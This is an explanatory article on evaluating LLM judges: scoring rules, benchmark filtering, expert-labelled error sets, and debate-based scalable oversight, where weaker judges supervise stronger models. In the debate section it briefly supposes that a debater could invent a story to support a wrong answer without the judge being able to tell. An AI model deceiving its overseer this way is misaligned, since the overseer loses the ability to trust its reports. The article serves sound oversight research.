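The last judge scores 50% because it makes the same choice in both orders. A score near 50% can therefore come from a judge that is consistent but ignorant, or from one that knows a fair amount and contradicts itself often. Tan and colleagues compare all scores with a random baseline of 50%, and describe GPT-4o's 50.86% with a plain prompt as no better than guessing. That would be true only if GPT-4o almost never contradicted itself. For a judge that can't declare ties,

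accuracy over single verdicts = share right in both orders + half the share with contradictory verdicts.

If GPT-4o's verdict changed with the order of the responses on 30% of the pairs, 66% of its single verdicts would be right, and it would have chosen the wrong response in both orders on only 19% of the pairs.

The published contradiction rates for fine-tuned judges (models with extra training in judging) show how much this can matter. Skywork's judge based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.4%, contradicted itself on 18.9% of the pairs, and never returned a tie. Its single verdicts were therefore right 62.9% of the time, although its score looks close to guessing. The 70B version scored 57.4%, and its single verdicts were right 66.6% of the time.

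A judge can score below 50% without preferring wrong responses. JudgeLM-7B scored 25.1%, about the same as random guessing, and contradicted itself on 59.7% of the pairs. PandaLM scored 13.1%, mainly because it called a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts. Mistral 7B, the base model of another judge in the study, scored 7.4% and chose the response shown first in 624 of 700 verdicts.

The rule also distorts comparisons between LLM judges and the reward models that Tan and colleagues tested. These reward models score each response separately, so the order makes no difference and guessing gives 50%. Skywork's reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3%, nine points more than the same developer's 8B judge. In single verdicts, the judge was right 62.9% of the time, so the scoring rule accounts for the entire gap in this case. Tan and colleagues take results like this as a sign that reward models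 generally outperform LLM judges.

Requiring two correct verdicts is still a sensible standard for choosing a judge, because a developer can't rely on a verdict that changes with the order of the responses. Li and colleagues use the same standard, and argue that a judge wrong in both orders is no more useful than one that keeps changing its verdict. They also tested judges on JudgeBench-Pro, which has 1,178 pairs with deliberately added biases. Of the conditions both benchmarks share, the one requiring correct verdicts in both orders had the largest average drop in accuracy from the original benchmark.

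Papers that report JudgeBench scores don't all follow this rule. *RTLC* (2026), which proposes a three-stage prompt for judges, defines accuracy as the share of pairs on which the judge returns the correct label, apparently with one verdict per pair. Random guessing then scores 50%, and a judge will usually score higher than under the original rule. A reader who compares two JudgeBench scores needs to know how many verdicts per pair each one is based on.

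### The published scores

The scores below are percentages from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models have since replaced all of these judges. In every row except the first, the judge wrote its own answer before comparing the two responses.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 44.16 | 47.96 | 66.07 | 61.90 | 50.86 |
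| GPT-4o | 50.65 | 54.08 | 75.00 | 59.52 | 56.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.34 | 66.33 | 66.07 | 64.29 | 64.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.09 | 82.65 | 80.36 | 92.86 | 73.14 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.99 | 69.39 | 83.93 | 83.33 | 70.57 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.53 | 89.80 | 87.50 | 100.00 | 80.86 |

GPT-4o judged 20 more of the 350 pairs correctly when it wrote its own answer first. The plain prompt told the judge to give no explanation, so some of the gain may come from being able to reason about the responses rather than from solving the question first. In coding, where having its own correct program helps the judge less, the score fell by one pair.

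Solve-and-compare could explain GPT-4o's score of 56.57%. If GPT-4o solved each question afresh for each order, guessed when its answer matched neither response, and never repeated the incorrect response's mistake, its solve rate of 54.6% would lead it to pick the correct response in both orders on about 60% of the pairs. Repeated mistakes would lower that 60%, and differences in difficulty between questions would raise it.

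OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their largest advantages over GPT-4o are in reasoning and coding. With its reasoning effort raised from low to high, o3-mini judged 20 more of the 98 reasoning pairs correctly, but only 7 more of the 154 knowledge pairs. More time probably helps a judge solve a puzzle or trace a program, but won't give it a fact it never learned. At high effort, o3-mini judged all 42 coding pairs correctly, so by early 2025 that category was too easy for the best judges.

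Small differences between judges mean little because the categories are small. In coding, a single pair changes a judge's score by 2.4 points. To check whether the benchmark is large enough, Tan and colleagues expanded the knowledge category from 154 pairs to 770 and tested six models again. The models ranked in the same order, but their scores moved by up to about four points. GPT-4o's fell from 50.65% to 46.49%.

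### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Preference Proxy Evaluations (Frick et al.) appeared in the same month as JudgeBench and also uses questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time. Its correctness part covers MMLU-Pro, MATH, GPQA, the programming set MBPP-Plus and IFEval, which tests whether a response follows instructions that a program can check. Four models that were small or inexpensive for their time (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini) answered up to 500 questions from each dataset, with 32 attempts per question. The final set has 2,555 combinations of model and question.

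With 32 samples, the filter's usual limits of 10% and 90% correct responses leave questions with between 4 and 28 correct ones. A short calculation shows what the larger number of samples achieves:

| True solve rate | Chance of entering with 5 samples (any mix) | Chance of entering with 32 samples (4 to 28 correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| 80% or 20% | 67% | 91% |
| 90% or 10% | 41% | 40% |
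| 95% or 5% | 23% | 7% |
| 98% or 2% | 10% | 0.4% |

With five samples, a question that the model solves 95% of the time still has a 23% chance of entering the set because of a wrong response. With 32 samples, the set contains more questions that the model truly answers inconsistently.

Neither filter handles lucky guesses well. Frick and colleagues set the 10% minimum partly to exclude responses that reach the right option through nonsensical reasoning. But on GPQA, the usual limits would keep 97% of the questions on which a model guesses blindly among the four options. The "correct" response in such a pair has no better reasoning than the incorrect one, so even a judge that checks every step has no good reason to prefer it. This may help explain why the LLM judges scored only 53% to 63% on GPQA. JudgeBench's knowledge pairs have the same weakness, though their questions have up to ten options,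 which makes lucky guesses less common.

For each question, Frick and colleagues draw five pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. The judge sees each pair once in a random order, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 68% over the five datasets with the prompt that makes judges write their own answer first, and 59% with a simpler prompt. Its accuracy with the first prompt was 23 points higher on MATH (86% against 63%) but only two points higher on MBPP-Plus (54% against 52%). Similarly, on JudgeBench, writing an answer first helped GPT-4o in mathematics but not in coding.

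Taking both responses from one model doesn't always remove length as a cue. Frick and colleagues include a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably always picks the longer response. It scored between 48% and 52% on four of the datasets, as expected if length doesn't indicate which response is correct, but only 31% on MBPP-Plus. A judge that always picked the shorter program would therefore have been right on about 69% of the MBPP-Plus pairs, while the best LLM judge scored 58%.

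### Later sets

Later benchmarks also use verified right and wrong responses, but some take them from more than one model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge one correct response and three incorrect ones for most questions, so guessing is right 25% of the time. People wrote some of the responses, and the rest come from a pool of 20 models. A question can therefore qualify because the models differ in ability, even if each model answers it consistently.

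This brings back the problem of mistakes that are too easy to spot. One question in the mathematics part asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. A wrong response calls it obtuse, claiming that 80° is greater than 90°. A judge can reject that without classifying the triangle. However, having three wrong responses instead of one makes guessing less effective. A judge that solves half of the questions and guesses on the rest gets 62.5%, compared with 75% on pairs.

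The 183 mathematics questions are unpublished and came from real users, so judges are less likely to have seen them in training. They had no trusted answers, so Malik and colleagues used a majority vote of the models' answers as a provisional key, then checked every item by hand. For the 475 factual questions, two language models marked each response separately, and the response was kept only if they agreed. This probably removes some labelling errors, but it also removes the responses that judges find hardest to assess, which matter most for testing them.

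*CodeJudgeBench* (2025) applies the same approach to programming. It pairs a good response with a bad one on problems from 1,055 contest tasks, and covers writing code, repairing it and writing tests for it. *M-JudgeBench*, from *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026), tests judges on questions that involve images. Some of its pairs come from one model and others from two, so researchers can compare a judge's accuracy with and without differences between the models. It also includes pairs in which the final answer is correct but the reasoning contains an error. On those pairs, a judge can't choose between the responses by comparing final answers, even if it can solve the question.

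## Cases where the judge lacks the knowledge or the text needed to answer

Solve-rate filters and mixed-outcome pairs both rely on questions that some model has already got wrong. Developers can also decide in advance what the judge will lack. They can choose expert material, such as surgical cases or olympiad proofs, that probably demands more knowledge or skill than the judge has, or ask about a text that the judge never sees.

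### Expert material with annotated errors

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) introduces five datasets of long solutions to specialist questions. Each solution has a label, and most flawed ones have a note on what the error is or where it occurs.

- Adversarial MedQA has 319 medical exam questions with GPT-4's answers, so the errors are GPT-4's own. The researchers chose the questions so that 80% of the answers were wrong. Two clinicians reviewed each answer.
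- CELS covers contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. OpenAI models argued for both answers to 113 two-option questions, and at least two specialists reviewed every sentence.
- GPQA Diamond Plus has 191 graduate-level science questions. Specialists, most of them with PhDs, checked a correct solution to each. They also reworked most of GPT-4's flawed solutions to fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet.
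- Modified TheoremQA has 95 questions, mostly from mathematics, science and engineering. GPT-4 planted an error in an expert's solution to each one, and the researchers reviewed the result.
- Python650 has 648 programming problems. Half come with a correct program and half with a bug that GPT-4 planted, many of which GPT-4 then failed to find.

Recchia and colleagues tested five models that were current in early 2025. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity. In CELS, the models judged single sentences instead of whole solutions.

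| Dataset | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3-mini | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 62 | 73 | 75 | 87 | 89 | 68 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 61 | 70 | 67 | 75 | 76 | – |
| Modified TheoremQA | 75 | 77 | 73 | 82 | 88 | – |
| Python650 | 68 | 70 | 75 | 87 | 97 | 98 |
| CELS law | 71 | 76 | 81 | 89 | 70 | 89 |
| CELS surgery | 71 | 86 | 84 | 86 | 89 | 91 |
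| CELS Lojban | 71 | 79 | 76 | 81 | 79 | 93 |

The best model scores close to or above the human score wherever there is one, except in Lojban. Models have presumably been trained on far less text in Lojban than on law or medicine.

A judge can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason, so the error notes allow a stricter test. Recchia and colleagues had a Claude model compare the error each judge named with the experts' description. On the medical answers, Llama rejected 24% of the flawed ones but named the right error in only 5%, so at most about a fifth of those rejections were for the right reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 96% of the flawed science solutions and named the first error in 53%. It also rejected 62% of the correct solutions, so many of its correct rejections probably came from a tendency to reject solutions whether or not they were flawed.

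Accuracy alone can't show whether a judge checked an answer or got lucky. But a low match rate between error descriptions doesn't always mean the judge failed, since experts also describe errors differently. When a clinician did the same task on the medical answers, the clinician's descriptions matched in only 34% of cases, compared with 66% for o3-mini. The hardest items were arguments that reached the right verdict on a program through faulty reasoning. o3-mini identified the flaw in 24% of these, and human programmers did so in 26%.

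Recchia and colleagues suggest using the differences between models to simulate supervising a stronger system. On Lojban, for example, Llama could act as the judge and supervise Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the experts' labels as the standard. Researchers call this "sandwiching" because the supervised system is better than the judge but worse than the experts.

However, the scores in the table measure how well a model judges arguments. A model that judges surgical arguments badly may still be able to answer many of the surgical questions, and the medical questions were chosen based on GPT-4's failures, not Llama's. A judge is less likely to be able to answer questions on specialist subjects, but developers still have to check whether it can.

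### Choosing the correct olympiad proof

In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) measured how often their judges could solve the problems. They collected the models' solutions to 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2009 and 2023. Seven evaluators marked the solutions. Each was a former national olympiad medallist or had, or was working towards, a relevant PhD. No more than 3.8% of any model's solutions were fully correct.

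The researchers then paired a correct solution from the website Art of Problem Solving with a wrong one written by a model. They told the judge that exactly one was correct and asked which. In a separate test, the judge marked single solutions. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Problems solved | Right choice in pairs | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
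| DeepSeek R1 | 3.8 | 57 | 48 | 43 |
| o3-mini | 3.3 | 52 | 26 | 31 |
| o1 | 1.9 | 50 | 31 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.0 | 49 | 52 | 50 |
| o1-mini | 0.0 | 46 | 36 | 45 |

A judge that relies on solve-and-compare should score 50% on pairs if it solves none of the problems, and at most 52% if it solves 3.8% of them. Four of the five models score within four points of 50%, so they show little sign of being able to check proofs they couldn't write. The faults in the wrong solutions weren't subtle. Typical ones were citing theorems that don't exist, or testing a few cases and declaring the general claim proved.

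DeepSeek's 57% is harder to interpret. If the test used most of the 455 problems, chance probably doesn't explain the score, and DeepSeek may have had some ability to check the solutions. But people wrote the correct solutions and models wrote the wrong ones, so a preference for the human style could also explain it. A preference for the model style could hide some real ability in the other models. Solutions on a website for competition enthusiasts may also skip steps, giving a strict judge a reason to reject them.

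One clear advantage of proofs as test material is that a judge can't grade them reliably by comparing final answers. On the problems that ask for a specific answer, DeepSeek gave the right one 63% of the time, but none of those solutions was fully correct, so a judge that looked only at the answer would have wrongly accepted them all.

Newer models have since replaced all five, so these problems may not be beyond a current judge.

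### Hiding the passage

Developers can create a gap more reliably by withholding the necessary facts from the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The stories are typically about 7,000 tokens long. The researchers kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly. They offered the judge the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, but didn't show it the story.

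In a debate, two models that could read the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They could quote from the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text exactly. In a consultancy, a single model argued for its assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked it questions.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
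| LLM | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | About 89% |

The last human figure comes from the original QuALITY annotators. Khan and colleagues expect it to be a lower bound for the questions they selected, which are easier to settle.

#### What the unaided score is for

The unaided score is the judge's accuracy when it sees only the question and the two options. Readers need this score to tell whether the judge learned the answer from the debate or already knew it. The judge might have seen the story in training, or one option might sound more plausible. The LLM's unaided score of 48% is no better than guessing, so its 76% must come from the debate. The humans' 60% is what they would score if they could work out a fifth of the answers without the story and guessed the rest.

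The score with the whole story sets a ceiling. It confirms that the questions have findable answers and that the judge understands the task. Khan and colleagues combine the three scores into the share of the gap that a method closes:

share recovered = (accuracy with help − unaided accuracy) / (accuracy with the text − unaided accuracy).

For the LLM judge, debate recovers (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 63% of the gap and consultancy 13%.

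Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested judges without hiding anything from them. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and the judges were people or weaker models.

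Although the material was obscure to the public, the five commercial models picked the true statement between 85% and 93% of the time before any debate. GPT-5.2 scored 90% after the debates, but it was not a weak judge to begin with, since Carro and colleagues report that it scored 85% beforehand. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that change wasn't statistically significant.

Human judges found the same statements hard. The researchers balanced the participants so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will tend to misjudge a statement about how the US regulated them. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate, while consultancy made no significant difference.

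To give the models similar handicaps, Carro and colleagues wrote true or false beliefs into their instructions. Before the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 91% with true beliefs and 13% with false ones, which averages to 52% and looks like guessing. A model told to hold a false belief still has the knowledge that contradicts it, so it is a poor stand-in for a judge that lacks that knowledge.

A judge can therefore average near 50% unaided while always getting some items right and others wrong. To find these items, developers need to have the judge attempt each item several times unaided, much as in a solve-rate filter.

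### A missing text and a missing ability

Suppose a question asks why a captain turned her ship around. A judge that hasn't read the story may need only one quotation to answer it, such as "the fuel gauge read empty". A quotation won't help a judge that has read an entire olympiad proof but can't tell whether the third step follows.

Khan and colleagues found that LLM judges were most accurate when they saw only the debaters' quotations, less accurate when they saw quotations with arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. This suggests that the judges were partly using the quotations to answer the question themselves, then comparing their answer with the debaters' answers. Khan and colleagues also point out that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to find out.

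*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* compared cases where the judge lacks the text with cases where it lacks the knowledge, using nine tasks of 128 questions each. In three tasks, only the debaters saw an article. In five others, including mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw the same material as the debaters. The last task used images that both the judge and the debaters could see. In the main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides.

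With a hidden article, debate raised accuracy above the unaided level for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. All the judges did best when they could read the article themselves. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering unaided |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
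| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

Success with hidden text is therefore weak evidence that a judge can supervise a system that reasons better than the judge does. The study calls the hidden article an artificial limit and predicts that future systems will surpass people in reasoning, creativity and knowledge as well as access to information. Khan and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation. But hidden text is a fair model of some real cases, such as an AI agent that has read a million lines of code for a supervisor who has time to read only a few pages.

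The design also isolates the effect of the passage, because the same judge can answer with and without it. Researchers can't switch a judge's mathematical ability on and off in this way, and the nearest substitute is to give it the correct solution. Recchia and colleagues gave a model the correct and the flawed solution together and asked for the first error. Its answer matched the experts' 74% of the time on GPQA Diamond Plus and 93% on Modified TheoremQA. Without the correct solution, the best judges matched them 65% and 75% of the time. The difference is a rough estimate of how much the judges lost by not having the solution.

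### What these designs cost

Expert labels are the largest expense. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question in Adversarial MedQA, or roughly 300 hours in total for two clinicians and 319 questions. Recchia and colleagues set aside 97 of the questions because neither clinician had chosen the official answer. In CELS, they excluded the 18% of sentences on which the reviewers disagreed. As in RewardBench 2, these exclusions probably remove many of the hardest cases along with the doubtful labels.

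What experts know about the test can affect their labels too. Partway through, the researchers told the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. One clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, while agreement in the other group of clinicians barely changed. Hiding a passage from the judge avoids much of the expense of expert labels, because careful readers can label a story without being specialists.

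Planted errors are easier to obtain than natural ones, but they may not resemble the mistakes a judge will face in use. Recchia and colleagues asked for a single clear first error in each flawed science solution, whereas real mistakes are often more diffuse. Experts also edited most of the flawed science solutions but accepted most of the correct ones as GPT-4 had drafted them, so a judge could in principle use signs of human editing to identify the flawed solutions.

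Later models also learn things that earlier ones didn't know. Adversarial MedQA was designed so that GPT-4 would get 80% of its questions wrong, but about a year later o3-mini could tell right answers from wrong ones on it with a balanced accuracy of 89%. A newer judge may even have learned the hidden passages in training, since the stories that Khan and colleagues used are freely available from Project Gutenberg. Developers can easily check this by running the questions again without the passage. With expert material, they have to measure each new judge's solve rate, and for proofs that means paying experts to mark its attempts.

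## What selection does to measured accuracy

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 response pairs. It can solve the questions behind 800 of them, and it picks the correct response in 95% of those pairs. On the other 200 pairs, it is right 55% of the time. The same judge scores 87% on the full set and 55% after a filter removes every question it can solve.

If a judge solves a share q of the questions, and its accuracy is a on the solved subset and b on the unsolved one, then

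accuracy on the full set = qa + (1 − q)b.

A perfect filter removes every question the judge can solve, so the judge's score falls to b. The drop is q(a − b), which is 0.8 × 40 = 32 points in the example. Its size depends on how easy the original questions were. If the same judge could solve 95% of the original pool, its score would fall from 93% to 55%, and if it could solve only 40%, from 71% to 55%. A large drop after filtering therefore doesn't mean that a judge is unusually bad at hard questions. A filter that relies on few samples lets some solvable questions through, which makes the drop smaller.

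### Reversed rankings

Filtering can also change which of two judges looks better. In this invented example, both judges solve the same 80% of the questions:

| | Accuracy on solved questions | Accuracy on unsolved questions | Full set | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 98% | 50% | 88.4% | 50% |
| Judge B | 90% | 65% | 85.0% | 65% |

Judge A wins on the full set because solved questions make up most of it. The two judges would tie if 35% of the questions were unsolved, and Judge B would win if more were. A developer should choose A if the judge will be able to solve most of what it grades, and B if the work will be beyond the judge's ability.

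Real rankings can also change because of noise. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied filtering on four datasets with 18 language models. The models answered questions instead of judging responses, but the selection problem is the same. For each filtering model, the researchers trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of the examples. They removed the examples that most of the classifiers got right, then tested all 18 models on the rest.

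In MNLI, one of the datasets, models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, and blind guessing gives about 33%. The models' ranking also changed depending on which model did the filtering. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the remaining examples may be so hard that every model is close to guessing and the ranking is mostly luck. On the two multiple-choice datasets, most models stayed well above chance and the stronger ones still tended to rank higher, which favours the second explanation.

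Judges near 50% on unsolved pairs have the same problem. With 200 pairs, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 3.5 points, so a ranking of judges at 52%, 54% and 56% means very little. The 15-point gap between Judge A and Judge B is about three times its standard error, so it probably reflects a real difference in skill.

### The share of correct responses

When each question has a single response to judge, keeping only the unsolved questions usually lowers the share of correct responses. Many common measures change with that share, even if the judge behaves exactly as before. The share stays at half when responses are judged in pairs, because each pair has one correct and one incorrect response.

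The example judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.5, so it accepts 90% of correct responses and rejects half of the incorrect ones. The last two rows show a judge that accepts every response.

| | 80% correct responses | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 70% | 58% |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
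| F1 if the judge accepts everything | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Balanced accuracy if the judge accepts everything | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When 80% of the responses are correct, the first judge has about the same F1 as one that accepts everything. The first judge is better only at rejecting incorrect responses, and F1 doesn't count those rejections. When only 20% of the responses are correct, the first judge's F1 falls by nearly half, even though it still accepts the same share of correct responses and the same share of incorrect ones.

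Kappa also falls, so some of the drop that Krumdick and colleagues found on single responses may come from a lower share of correct responses in the unsolved subset. Their results on pairs don't have this problem.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for using balanced accuracy to choose judges, and their argument starts from what many developers use judges for, which is comparing how often different models succeed. If a model's true success rate is x, a judge will report

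y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x).

If two models differ by Δx in their true success rates, the judge will therefore report a difference of

Δy = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × Δx.

The factor in brackets is called Youden's J. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so the two measures always rank judges in the same order. The judge in the table has a J of 0.4. If one model succeeds 60% of the time and another 70%, their success rates as measured by this judge will be 74% and 78%, which shrinks a ten-point difference to four points.

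In one of the real cases that Collot and colleagues describe, two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which contained one. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses. The second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has higher accuracy and F1, but the first has higher balanced accuracy, at 0.81 compared with 0.75. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the judge with the highest accuracy and 61.7% for the one with the highest F1. The simulation drew sensitivities and false-alarm rates evenly from 0 to 1, so it includes many judges that nobody would use, and the advantage of balanced accuracy may be smaller among good ones.

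Balanced accuracy doesn't suit every purpose. A developer who uses a judge to select training data may care mainly about the share of accepted responses that are correct, which depends on the mix of correct and incorrect responses. Balanced accuracy also corrects only for that mix. If a judge rejects more correct responses when questions are hard, as Zhou and colleagues found, its sensitivity and balanced accuracy will both be lower on the unsolved subset. That part of the drop is a real difference in how the judge performs.

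### Wrong labels

Keeping only the questions a judge gets wrong also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer key, because the judge rarely gives the answer in the key to those questions.

If 2% of 1,000 questions have a wrong key and the judge solves 80% of the other 980, its unsolved subset contains 196 sound questions and 20 mislabelled ones, so about 9% of the subset is mislabelled. If e is the share of mislabelled questions in the pool and s is the judge's solve rate on the sound ones, the share in the unsolved subset is

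e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s)).

The problem gets worse as judges improve, because the sound questions drop out and the errors stay:

| Solve rate on sound questions | Sound questions left | Mislabelled questions left | Mislabelled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 490 | 20 | 4% |
| 80% | 196 | 20 | 9% |
| 95% | 49 | 20 | 29% |
| 99% | 10 | 20 | 67% |

The formula assumes that when the answer key is wrong, the judge never gives the same wrong answer. If it does, the question ends up in its solved subset.

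These errors usually lower the score of a good judge. When the answer key is wrong, the response labelled correct is wrong, and the one labelled incorrect may be right. Suppose the judge picks the response labelled correct in 55% of the 196 sound pairs, and picks the response that is actually correct in all 20 mislabelled pairs. It then scores 50% on the unsolved subset and appears to be guessing. On the full set, these 20 errors could lower its score by at most two points.

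Wrong labels can also reverse a ranking. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cites earlier work in which benchmarks with many wrong labels led people to choose the weaker model. Suppose one judge is right on 60% of the 196 sound pairs and picks the truly correct response in 18 of the 20 mislabelled pairs, but gets no credit for those 18. It scores 55%. A second judge is right on only 57% of the sound pairs and picks the correct response in 8 of the mislabelled ones, so it gets credit for the other 12. It scores 57% and looks like the better judge. This can easily happen, because many questions with wrong keys aren't difficult, and a better judge will often know the true answer.

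#### How common the errors are

*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) audits Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician read every problem statement twice and edited 647 of them (14.6%). Many of these edits only fixed formatting, so 14.6% isn't an error rate. A more useful figure is 5.6%, the share of problems that the mathematician tagged as unsuitable for marking against an exact answer. These 247 problems include 115 that ask for a proof, 61 with an image and 54 that ask for an estimate.

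Models can give good answers to such problems and still fail them. On 28 of the image problems, GPT-5 correctly replied that it lacked the information to solve them, since the text referred to a missing image. One of the study's two judges marked all 28 replies incorrect, and the other marked 27 incorrect. On an estimation problem, GPT-5 gave an answer worth 18.44 of 20 points under the contest's scoring rule, but the judge marked it wrong because it didn't equal the exact value. If a model failed all 247 tagged problems and solved 85% of the others, the tagged problems would make up 28% of its unsolved subset.

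After setting these problems aside, Ballon and colleagues still found errors in the dataset. They gave both judges the reference answers and had them mark GPT-5's answers to the remaining 4,181 problems. The judges disagreed on 338. Two mathematicians examined 100 of the disagreements and traced 14 to faults in the dataset: 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers and three badly posed problems. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists four pairs, the largest being (3, 1) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, since 85 is divisible by 17, and GPT-5 correctly described an infinite family of solutions. A filter that relied on the reference answer would classify this problem as one that GPT-5 can't solve.

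The 14% applies only to the disagreements. If that rate held for all 338 disagreements, about 47 problems would be faulty, or 1.1% of the 4,181. The true share is probably higher, because Ballon and colleagues didn't check the reference answers on which the judges agreed.

Software tests have the same weakness. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which models fix problems in real software, and a fix counts as correct if it passes the tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had tests that reject working solutions. At least 16% of the whole benchmark is therefore faulty, but a test set made only of the often-failed problems would be mostly faulty.

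Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern without checking any keys. Five people had labelled each example in MNLI and in a similar dataset, SNLI, and the majority label became the key. The stronger the filtering model, the less the labellers had agreed on the remaining examples. Phang and colleagues caution that low agreement can mean that an example is mislabelled, ambiguous or just difficult.

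#### Errors in the marking

Grading is often faulty even when the answer key is correct. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that people inspected the first 100 questions of GSM8K, as marked by a widely used automatic grading system, and found about 30 invalid. About 28 of these had grading faults, about one had a wrong key, and one was ambiguous.

The marker can be a language model too. Ballon and colleagues compared two judges, GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge, a small model trained to check answers against the references in Omni-MATH. Among the disagreements the mathematicians examined, excluding those with dataset faults, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4%, mostly because it didn't recognise that two expressions were equal. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 because the reference answer was 1/2 + √93/6.

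Such errors can fill an unsolved subset with questions that the model did solve. Gemini 3 Pro failed 10.1% of the 4,181 problems according to GPT-5 mini and 16.6% according to Omni-Judge. If all of GPT-5 mini's marks were correct, Gemini had solved at least 39% of the problems that Omni-Judge put in its unsolved subset. The effect differs between models, since the two markers gave Kimi K2 Thinking almost the same failure rate (13.1% and 13.0%). Gemini ranked first of five models with GPT-5 mini as the marker, and Kimi ranked first with Omni-Judge. The markers also differed more on hard problems. Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest quarter of the problems and 12.0 points lower on the hardest quarter, which supplies most of the questions in a filtered set.

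JudgeBench keeps only questions with mixed outcomes, which gives some protection against wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong and GPT-4o gives the true answer every time, the program marks every response wrong and the question is excluded. But if GPT-4o makes one mistake that matches the key, the question enters the benchmark with its labels reversed.

### The penalty on the selecting model

A test set of one model's failures is harder for that model than for others of similar ability. To measure this penalty in JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues built a second set with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of GPT-4o. Claude gave both right and wrong answers to 233 of the 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 347 for GPT-4o, and the second set is smaller, with 270 pairs.

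| Judge | GPT-4o's pairs | Claude's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |

Claude's score fell by 19.5 points, taking it from clearly ahead of GPT-4o to clearly behind. Differences in subject matter explain little of this. The second set has a larger share of knowledge questions, but if Claude had kept its original accuracy in each category, the new mix would have lowered its score by only half a point. A preference for its own writing can't explain the fall either, because Claude wrote both responses in every pair.

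The solve-and-compare formula suggests two causes. Claude is less likely to solve questions that it answers inconsistently, which lowers its s. It has also already made the mistake in the wrong response once and may well make it again, which raises its m. For example, two judges might be equally good in general, but on these pairs the selecting model solves 50% of the questions and repeats the mistake in the pair in 60% of its failures, while the other judge solves 70% and makes that mistake in 20% of its failures. The formula then gives an accuracy of 60% for the selecting model and 82% for the other judge.

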